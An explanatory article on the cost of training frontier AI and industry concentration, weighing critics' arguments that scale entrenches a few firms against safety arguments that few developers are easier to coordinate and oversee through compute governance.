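# Scale and industry concentration in AI: the critics' case and the safety case

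## What building AI at scale costs and who supplies it

Industry concentration in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which a few firms hold most of the market for AI or for an input that AI developers need, such as advanced chips. The companies that train the most capable models spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and few others can raise that much. People who worry about AI disagree over whether having so few developers is a danger or a safeguard.

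Most of the arguments come from two loosely defined camps. Critics of corporate power, whom commentators often group under the label "AI ethics", object that a handful of companies decide what gets built and for whom. People concerned with catastrophic risk, usually labelled "AI safety", worry that AI systems could escape human control or help someone cause mass casualties, and some of them think a small number of developers is easier to oversee. The camps overlap. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can oversee AI through its hardware, partly because so few companies make it, but also lists concentration of power among the risks of doing so.

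### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. To train a language model, the developer breaks a mass of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time a chatbot answers.

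Sastry and colleagues name three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computing capacity that developers need to build, train and run models. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, it comes from physical machines that somebody has to manufacture, house and power.

The compute a model needs can be calculated from its size and the number of tokens it processes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts training at roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Inference needs only two operations per parameter, but it needs them for every token for as long as people use the model.

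Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, peaks at just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, though no training run sustains that rate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that developers get 15 to 35% of the peak in the main phase of training and that an hour on one chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00. At 25% and $2, training the hypothetical model takes about 6.7 million chip-hours and costs around $13.5 million. Ten thousand chips would finish the training in four weeks. If both the model and the dataset were ten times larger, training would cost a hundred times as much, or about $1.35 billion.

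Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their total peak computing speed.

### The layers of the industry

Most companies that design AI chips do not manufacture them. Nvidia is the largest designer, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also have their own designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and on the Dutch firm ASML, the only company that builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest features on silicon. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers, which in late 2025 were probably the memory makers. Huawei now relies on a separate manufacturing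 chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and a frontier project runs tens or hundreds of thousands of them together in data centres. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Building one takes about two years. The largest data centre known in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

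The biggest owners of data centres, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. Several of them also run cloud businesses, renting out computing by the hour. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that hyperscalers' capital investment would be $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

Model developers use this capacity to train and run models. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Epoch AI counted five developers as leading in compute at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, although it estimated that most of the world's AI compute probably went to other uses. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters so that others can run and modify the models. These are called open-weight models.

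The top layer is products. A developer may sell its model directly, as a chatbot or a coding assistant, or charge other companies for access so they can build it into their own software. A customer may never deal with a chip company or know whose data centre runs the model.

Some companies operate in several layers. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents them out, trains frontier models and sells products built on those models. OpenAI and Anthropic began as model developers and have bought much of their computing from cloud companies, some of which compete with them.

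### How scale became the norm

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, three researchers at the University of Toronto, won an annual contest in which programs label photographs. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that the right label was missing from their program's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network, which became known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and learned from about 1.2 million labelled images. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs) of a kind sold to video-game players. The researchers wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the memory on those chips and by how long they were willing to let training run, and they expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price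 of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) traces to AlexNet the working assumption that larger models, datasets and computing budgets are the main way to improve AI.

Seven years later, *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019), turned the pattern into a general claim. Sutton reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that in each field, researchers tried to build in human knowledge of the task, did well for a while, and then lost to programs that relied less on such knowledge and more on computation. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 used massive search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. Sutton's explanation was that computation keeps getting cheaper, so the methods that can use more of it eventually win. This argument depends on falling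 prices and gives no particular reason to spend more money every year, which the industry went on to do.

The reason to spend came in 2020, in the form of a curve. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly as the model, the dataset or the compute grew. The network's proportions hardly mattered; they could vary the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. For compute spent in the most efficient way, they fitted this equation:

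L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the data. The formula is a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage.

With an exponent as small as 0.05, that percentage is small too. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3.4%. A 10% cut takes 0.9^(−1/0.05) = 0.9^(−20), or about 8.2, times the compute. A second 10% cut takes another eightfold increase, bringing the total to about 68 times the original compute. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the original compute.

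Strictly speaking, the 10% is a cut in the reducible loss. Some loss remains at any budget because earlier text doesn't fully determine what a writer will say next. The 2020 equation has no term for that floor, though Kaplan and colleagues said the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. If there is a floor, cutting the total loss by 10% takes more than the eightfold increase.

The loss also does not measure usefulness, so the equation does not predict what a model with 10% less loss can do that the old one could not. Developers valued the equation because they could train small models, extend the curve, and estimate the loss of a far larger one before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues also advised putting most of any new compute into a bigger model, so a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. *Agentic Large Language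 Models* (2026) links that advice to very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. DeepMind researchers revised the advice in 2022 in favour of more text, but under either version a better model takes more compute.

Developers have since extended scaling from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that performance at this stage also follows predictable curves as compute grows. Developers also let models compute for longer on each question at inference. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models and found that the best attainable performance rose steadily with the compute allowed.

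### What frontier training costs

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), is that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 every year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) give more detail about their method in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their main method covered 45 models and counted the electricity and hardware wear from each model's final training run, not the full purchase price of the chips. They calculated that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held.

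Over three years, growth of 2.4 times a year compounds to a 14-fold increase, while 3.5 times a year compounds to a 43-fold increase. Epoch AI gives no error range for the higher rate, but its other figures are consistent with it. The compute that goes into frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 shows that developers' spending has to grow about 3.4-fold a year to make up the difference. The falling prices in Sutton's argument are real, but they account for only a modest part of the growth in compute.

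Other evidence suggests slower growth. In *The price of the frontier*, Dror Poleg charted the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. It had risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is closer to doubling each year. The chart can include only models whose compute someone has estimated, so it may omit the most expensive ones. The public evidence supports a growth rate between 2 and 3.5 times a year, but probably not a more precise estimate.

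The price of a training run is a poor guide to the cost of competing, because a developer must first pay for experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 12% respectively. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but at all three companies the rest of the research and development compute cost several times more than the final runs. A competitor that can learn from the leader's results may be able to skip some of that research.

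Most of the money goes on hardware. Epoch AI's breakdown of development costs for several leading models attributes 47 to 67% to chips and other equipment, 29 to 49% to research staff, and 2 to 6% to energy. Whole-company budgets have grown even faster than the cost of single training runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. By then the largest developers were planning infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far more than their profits could cover, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out, so they need outside capital or other companies' data centres.

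### Measuring concentration

A common measure of industry concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so if one of the four has 70% and the others 10% each, the score is 5,200.

The score depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography, so that market scores the maximum of 10,000. Chatbot subscriptions, rented computing and the world's stock of H100-equivalents would each give a different score, even though Google has a share in all three.

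## The critics' argument that the pursuit of scale concentrates the industry

Critics of the industry argue that much of the expense of frontier AI was avoidable. They say researchers and companies made bigger models the goal, which benefited the firms that already owned the most computers, and that those firms now have good reason to keep the goal in place.

Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker set out the argument most fully, in a paper they presented in 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Varoquaux is a machine-learning researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Luccioni worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal. They accept that scale has helped with many tasks, but complain that the field pays too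 much attention to it and too little to other research.

### How a research norm raises costs

The argument starts with how AI researchers judge each other. A handful of benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, define the state of the art. Beating it brings best-paper awards, tenure and funding, and for a decade or more larger models have tended to beat smaller ones. Peer reviewers also encourage larger models. Varoquaux and colleagues quote a reviewer who, in 2024, wondered whether the problem a paper addressed would vanish with more data and a bigger model, and asked for a demonstration. Good scientific practice also requires running an experiment many times, for instance to choose its settings fairly, which multiplies the cost of each increase in model size. Most university labs cannot afford this and turn to industry for computing.

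Hardware prices have not fallen fast enough to offset the growth of models. The paper estimates that the parameter counts of large models double every five months, a more than fivefold increase each year, while the price of a gigabyte of memory has barely moved in a decade. A model's parameters have to sit in memory whenever it runs, so a larger model costs more to use as well as to train. The paper also cites Neil Thompson and others, who reviewed 1,527 machine-learning papers and estimated that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in AlexNet's contest, would take 567 times more compute.

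Varoquaux and colleagues argue that much of this scale is unnecessary. A model of about one gigabyte outlines organs in medical scans well, and beyond a certain size, bigger models hardly do better. On the tables of figures in company databases, decision-tree methods predict better than neural networks and run faster. One team found no difference between deep learning and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, in predicting seizures after epilepsy surgery. A robot that can serve dishes uses a vision network with 11 million parameters, less than a fifth as many as AlexNet had.

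These examples are good evidence about the tasks they cover, although scores on such tests had to flatten eventually because a program cannot do better than outline every organ correctly. They are weaker evidence about open-ended work such as writing large programs, where frontier developers' newer and more expensive models have kept improving.

### Chips, rented computers and investors' money

A lab that pursues scale needs chips, and when Varoquaux and colleagues were writing, an H100 cost up to $40,000. People in the industry had begun to sort companies into the "GPU rich" and the "GPU poor". AlexNet's inventors used only two video-game chips, but the paper cites a 2018 report that Nvidia had changed its licence to prohibit using such chips in data centres. Most developers outside the large cloud companies therefore rent them. The cloud companies also benefited most from the chip shortage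 because they had privileged access to the supply.

Much of the money that AI start-ups raise goes to cloud providers. The paper cites an estimate from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that start-ups pay them up to 80 or 90% of the capital from their early funding rounds. That capital often came from cloud providers to begin with. Three of them supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023.

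Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a start-up, which spends $800 million of it on the cloud company's computing services. The cloud company gets shares in the start-up and $800 million in revenue, less the cost of providing the services. An ordinary investor who puts in $1 billion gets only the shares. The cloud company can therefore afford to outbid other investors, and the start-up comes to depend on a supplier that may also be a competitor.

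The AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker co-founded, makes a similar case in its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*. The report's second chapter, *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, describes the best-known deal of this kind. OpenAI got computing from Microsoft at a fraction of the usual cost. In return, it committed to spending billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft a share of its future revenue. By 2025 the arrangement was no longer exclusive, but OpenAI was still spending more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services and owed Microsoft 20% of revenue. OpenAI also had some leverage, since its board could trigger a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology.

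The same companies own the main routes to customers. A business that already rents servers from Microsoft or Amazon can add an AI model to its existing contract, and Google can put its Gemini model in front of everyone who uses its search engine. Start-ups that build on another company's model also risk having that company compete with them. Jasper licensed GPT from OpenAI and sold a writing assistant based on it, then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which offered much the same service. Varoquaux and colleagues compare this with complaints that Amazon used data about the sellers on its marketplace to design competing products.

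### Who gains from the belief in scale

Companies with these advantages have a reason to keep promoting scale. The AI Now Institute writes that the bigger-is-better paradigm "lines up neatly with the incentives of Big Tech", because large technology companies control the computing, the data, the expertise and the ways of making money from the result. It says these companies moved quickly to hire AI researchers around 2012, once it was clear that existing methods improved with more data and computing. Varoquaux and colleagues add that stock-market indices now depend heavily on a few technology companies, so investors also have a reason to want the pursuit of scale to continue.

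A company's financial incentive to believe in scale does not prove that the incentive shaped its belief. The company can hold the belief sincerely, and scaling laws gave developers a technical reason to do so. The critics' argument does not require a conspiracy, because if believing in scale is profitable, the companies that believe in it will have the most money to spend on research.

Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, made a starker version of the argument a year before ChatGPT. She argued that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing that a few companies controlled, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Relying on such AI, she said, gave those companies power over the direction of the field and over the universities that wanted to study it. She compared this to the US military's influence on science during the Cold War,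 which in her account shaped what academics produced and punished those who dissented.

The essay and the later paper are partly inconsistent. Whittaker credited the decade's progress mainly to scale. Varoquaux and colleagues, including Whittaker, stress how much came from better architectures and training methods, and note that performance varies as much among models of similar size as among models of different sizes. If the essay is right, a field that had not scaled up would have missed most of the progress. The critics could accept that and still object, but they would then be arguing that the progress did not justify the harm that came with it, which is harder to show than that the same progress was possible with less harm.

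### The rebound argument

Engineers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing, but Varoquaux and colleagues point to the rebound effect, or Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency can lead people to use more of a resource. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power was worth using in more places.

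The critics' example from AI is AlexNet. Graphics chips ran neural networks so much more efficiently than ordinary processors that graduate students with a home-made set-up could beat models that had taken tens of thousands of processors to train. Researchers could have matched the old results for much less money, but they bought more chips to get better results. By 2024, twelve years after AlexNet, Meta alone was on course to spend an estimated $18 billion on graphics chips in a single year.

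When the price of computing falls, a rebound in use raises total spending only if demand responds strongly enough to price, with an elasticity above 1. If the price is p and demand has a constant elasticity ε, buyers purchase an amount proportional to p^(−ε) and spend a total proportional to p^(1−ε). If the price halves and the elasticity is 0.5, buyers use 41% more computing but spend 29% less. With an elasticity of 1.5, they use 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more.

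The growth in spending after AlexNet suggests that demand was elastic, but the evidence is imperfect. AlexNet made neural networks cheaper to train and also showed how well they could work, which could have increased spending on its own.

Higher spending also does not necessarily lead to fewer firms. Cheaper personal computers raised total spending on computers and brought in new manufacturers. A rebound concentrates the industry only if it also raises the amount each competitor has to spend.

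### Fixed costs and the number of firms

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) examines competitors' costs. Training a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, is a fixed cost, which the developer pays whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, while a single answer costs very little to produce. The developer with the most users can spread the fixed cost across more people and charge the least. The same model can also do different tasks, such as planning holidays and checking computer code, so the developer of a general model has a cost advantage over a set of specialists.

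Vipra and Korinek conclude that the frontier tends towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. A single producer would be efficient in the narrow sense that nobody would pay to train a second model for the same tasks, but it would also have great power over prices. They expected lively competition behind the frontier, because developers there can manage with older chips and less specialised staff.

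Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek thought that even a fixed cost this high would not keep competitors out for long if it stayed the same. They saw the serious barrier as the need to keep building larger models.

The economist John Sutton (not the Sutton of *The Bitter Lesson*) had explained why such costs might keep rising. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of food and drink industries in six countries, he distinguished two kinds of sunk cost, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Exogenous sunk costs come from the technology. A sugar refiner, for example, needs a plant of a certain size, and if the market grows while the cost of a plant does not, there is room for more refiners. Endogenous sunk costs are ones that firms choose, such as advertising or research that makes customers prefer their product.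 A larger market makes that preference more valuable, so the leading firms spend more and the others must match them or lose customers, which means the market can grow indefinitely without ever having room for many firms.

The cost of training a frontier model looks like an endogenous sunk cost. Developers choose how much to spend, the money buys a better product, and they cannot recover that money once a newer model replaces the old one. But they can reuse or rent out the chips, so only part of the total is sunk.

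Suppose that AI developers together earn $50 billion in gross profit (revenue minus the cost of running the models) over one generation of models, and that each must spend $5 billion per generation to stay at the frontier. Ten firms can split the market equally and break even. If total gross profit then doubles to $100 billion while each firm's cost rises to $20 billion, only five can break even.

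The result reverses if revenue grows faster than cost. If gross profit rises fourfold, to $200 billion, while the cost of a generation only doubles, to $10 billion, the industry has room for twenty firms.

The number of firms a market can support is its total gross profit divided by each firm's cost of staying in, so the number falls if costs grow faster than gross profit. If each developer's total costs grew 3.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate for training costs, and gross profit only doubled each year, a market that could support ten firms would support three after two years. If gross profit also grew 3.5-fold a year, all ten could stay.

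Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of their earlier paper, reach the same conditional result. As investment rises, a market of a given size can support fewer firms, but the market is growing too, and they could not say whether investment or the market would grow faster. They suspected that this pressure on firms had already contributed to several deals in 2024. In one, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.AI.

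They also describe a feedback loop that the simple model leaves out. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so a developer with a better model may build the next one faster. If progress does not get harder too quickly, a small lead could grow until nobody else can catch up.

John Sutton's mechanism requires enough customers to be willing to pay for the best product, which is a problem for the critics. If most tasks do not need a large model, as Varoquaux and colleagues argue, well-informed customers would buy small models from small firms, and rising costs at the frontier would matter much less. The critics can reply that customers also believe larger models are better, whether or not they are. Sutton's theory allows for this, since advertising is profitable whenever it persuades buyers that a product is better.

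### The harms the critics allege

Varoquaux and colleagues expect concentration to slow innovation. They cite personal computing, which changed quickly in the 1990s. They say innovation fell after a few firms came to control its software, because those firms had little incentive to improve their products and competitors could not reach customers. AI innovation had not slowed when Korinek and Vipra studied it. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in under 20 months and cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92%. The slowdown is still a forecast of what will happen if competition ends.

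Critics also allege that high costs weaken a company's principles. In 2024 OpenAI softened its ban on using its products for "military and warfare", and it later formed a partnership with the defence company Anduril. Varoquaux and colleagues link these decisions to OpenAI's need for revenue and its ties to Microsoft, which already worked with the US military. They object that the public had no say. The timing fits their explanation but does not prove it. The pressure they describe also comes more from high costs than from concentration, because a developer with the same costs and twenty competitors would need revenue at least as much.

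Vipra and Korinek also warn that if much of the economy comes to run on one or a few models, a single flaw can cause failures in many places at once.

The critics' broadest charge is that concentration weakens the checks on power. Varoquaux and colleagues argue that every other risk of AI becomes harder to contain when only a few actors can run the largest systems. They also ask what such control would mean under more authoritarian conditions.

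In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) grants that concentration is not wrong in itself and that large firms can provide reliable services and make sophisticated tools widely available. He argues that the risk to people's rights is greatest when four conditions coincide: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, they cannot easily replace the provider, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. A cloud company that suspended a hospital's account in those conditions would be acting much like a public authority, but under a private contract.

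### New entrants and the critics' reply

The number of capable developers rose for a while, which would not be expected if rising costs were driving them out. In May 2023 a senior Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection against open-weight competitors. Vipra and Korinek disagreed at the time, citing research in which small models trained on ChatGPT's answers could imitate it on general questions but lacked the breadth and depth of the leading models.

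By November 2024 the engineer's view looked stronger. Korinek and Vipra reported that 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users choose the better of two models' answers to the same request. The leaders were close together. OpenAI's best model had a 55.3% chance of beating Google's on a given request, and a 57.7% chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. xAI, the forerunner of SpaceXAI, ranked third 17 months after Elon Musk founded it. Many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. Korinek and Vipra wrote that if competition stayed that fierce, there would be little reason to worry about concentration among developers.

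Two months later the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that was comparable to OpenAI's latest but had needed a fraction of the compute. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day.

The AI Now Institute replies that DeepSeek changed less than it seemed to. The final training run was cheap, but advanced reasoning still took heavy computing at inference. Many people also believed that DeepSeek had trained its model on the output of OpenAI's model, a technique called distillation. If so, somebody had to pay for the expensive model first. Any savings would probably lead to greater use, as Jevons had argued about coal.

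The AI Now Institute's main point is that an entrant that rents its computing pays a cloud company for every answer its chatbot gives. CoreWeave, a younger cloud company, might have offered an alternative, but almost all its business turned out to come from large technology companies such as Microsoft. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The institute takes this as a sign that cheap models favour companies that already have products and customers.

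This reply concedes much of the original claim, which was that scale leaves room for few developers. The new claim is that many developers depend on a few suppliers. That may well be true, but only figures on who owns the computing can establish it. The AI Now Institute also states the claim in a form that is hard to refute, arguing that the cloud companies gain from their control of supply if computing stays scarce and from lower costs if it becomes cheap. The best evidence against the claim would be developers that no longer need the cloud companies. SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2 and is not usually listed as a hyperscaler, is at least one candidate.

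The crowded field of 2024 is also consistent with the critics' argument. Korinek and Vipra compare it with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies accepted losses in the hope of surviving, and a few eventually took most of the market. They read xAI's quick rise as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", though few are. If prices only cover running costs, gross profit in the fixed-cost model is close to zero, so the number of developers depends on how long investors are willing to cover the losses.

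## The safety argument that few developers are easier to coordinate and oversee

Some people concerned with catastrophic risk see an advantage if only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier AI. They expect a small field to race less recklessly. They also think that a few companies could agree on limits more easily than many could, and that governments can watch a few large projects more easily than many small ones. These claims rest on different evidence, and it is possible to accept one and doubt the others.

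### Racing

Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work to avoid falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of that pressure.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which is so powerful that coming second is worth little. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

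Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. When µ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes all of them.

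In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But if it was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so that s × e/µ = 1/n. This gives s = µ/(en), and therefore:

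Probability of disaster = 1 − µ/(en)

If µ is larger than en, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. With µ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The risk rises because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the accident it might cause, not because cutting corners becomes more rewarding.

In this example, if the teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

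Adding teams can also lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas make five teams safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8. The risk in that range is small anyway. It is about 5% where the two curves cross, and at µ = 5 it is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to change the number of teams, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

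The percentages come from invented inputs, so they don't measure the actual odds of a disaster. The model's structure is more informative, and it qualifies the case for a small field. In the no-information version, the number of teams affects the risk only through its product with their enmity. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 run the same risk as two with an enmity of 1, so merging four civil competitors into two hostile blocs might not reduce the risk.

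The risk also depends on the size of the lead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity e (up to a maximum of 1), however many teams are behind it. If the leader were more cautious, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to take more risk to overtake it. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 runs a 90% risk of disaster. Smaller fields are safer because the average lead is wider. With µ at 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. But two evenly matched companies would be more dangerous than ten with one clear leader.

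It is also doubtful that the first company to build advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI development may be a race without a finishing line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. Latecomers can also benefit from the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. If coming first is worth little, companies have less reason to take risks for it. Drug companies hurry to market as well, but regulation and liability make it expensive for them to sell unsafe medicines.

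### Agreement

Companies that would rather not race could agree on limits, but the number of relationships between them grows much faster than the number of companies. A group of n companies has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four companies have 6 and twenty have 190. All twenty could sign a single agreement, but each would still want to know whether the other nineteen were keeping it. An inspector they all trusted would replace those 190 relationships with twenty, one with each company. Having few companies is therefore most useful where no such inspector exists.

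Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analysed a game between two companies. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety and defects if it does not. The companies can still compete on research and products. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. Cooperating is rational when:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

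Here a is the payoff if both cooperate, b is the payoff from cooperating alone, c is the payoff from defecting while the other cooperates, and d is the payoff if both defect. Anything that raises p, a or b, or lowers c or d, makes cooperation more likely.

Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company then does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Now suppose that a liability law cuts the payoff for defecting alone from 4 to 2. Cooperating becomes the better choice for a company that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate, so the decision now depends on how much each company trusts the other.

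The same payoffs show how the number of companies could matter. Suppose that cooperation pays off only if every other company cooperates, and that a company thinks each of the others has an independent 90% chance of cooperating. With four companies, the chance that the other three all cooperate is 0.9³, or 73%, which is high enough to make cooperating the better choice. With twenty, the chance is 0.9¹⁹, or 14%, and the company does better by defecting. Requiring every company to cooperate may overstate the difficulty for large groups, because one small laggard among twenty might do little damage. The example also leaves out that companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish defectors.

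In their paper on cooperation, Askell and colleagues listed the effect of the number of developers as a question for further research and did not conclude that fewer would be better. Sastry and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper, along with *Racing to the Precipice*, when they suggest that coordination could become harder if many states had large computing capacity. That is plausible, but the paper on cooperation supports it only indirectly.

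Askell and colleagues put more weight on enforcement in their examples from other industries. They compare two self-regulation schemes in the United States and report that the nuclear industry's is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's. They suggest this is because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties.

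A small group of companies that can easily agree on a safety standard would also find it easy to fix prices, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. Askell and colleagues say that joint safety research has to comply with that law.

Askell and colleagues want developers to be more open, so that each can see that the others are behaving responsibly. In the racing model, however, knowing rivals' capabilities usually increases the danger. Developers could share their safety procedures with each other and show their capabilities only to an inspector, but a good report on a model's dangers reveals a lot about what the model can do.

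OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known promise to stop racing. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The company left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

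In the racing model, the promise removes one team and reduces OpenAI's enmity towards a responsible winner to zero. The promise would do more good in a small field. If two companies stand down, the leader has some room to be careful when only one other company remains, but very little when seventeen do. OpenAI would also have had to decide for itself whether a rival was responsible enough and close enough to success, and no outsider could have forced it to act.

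OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. A company can easily withdraw a promise it made alone, so a durable agreement would need other signatories or a regulator to enforce it.

### Oversight through compute

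Governments would not have to rely on developers' promises if they could see what the developers were doing and stop it. Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a better target than data, algorithms or skilled staff because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

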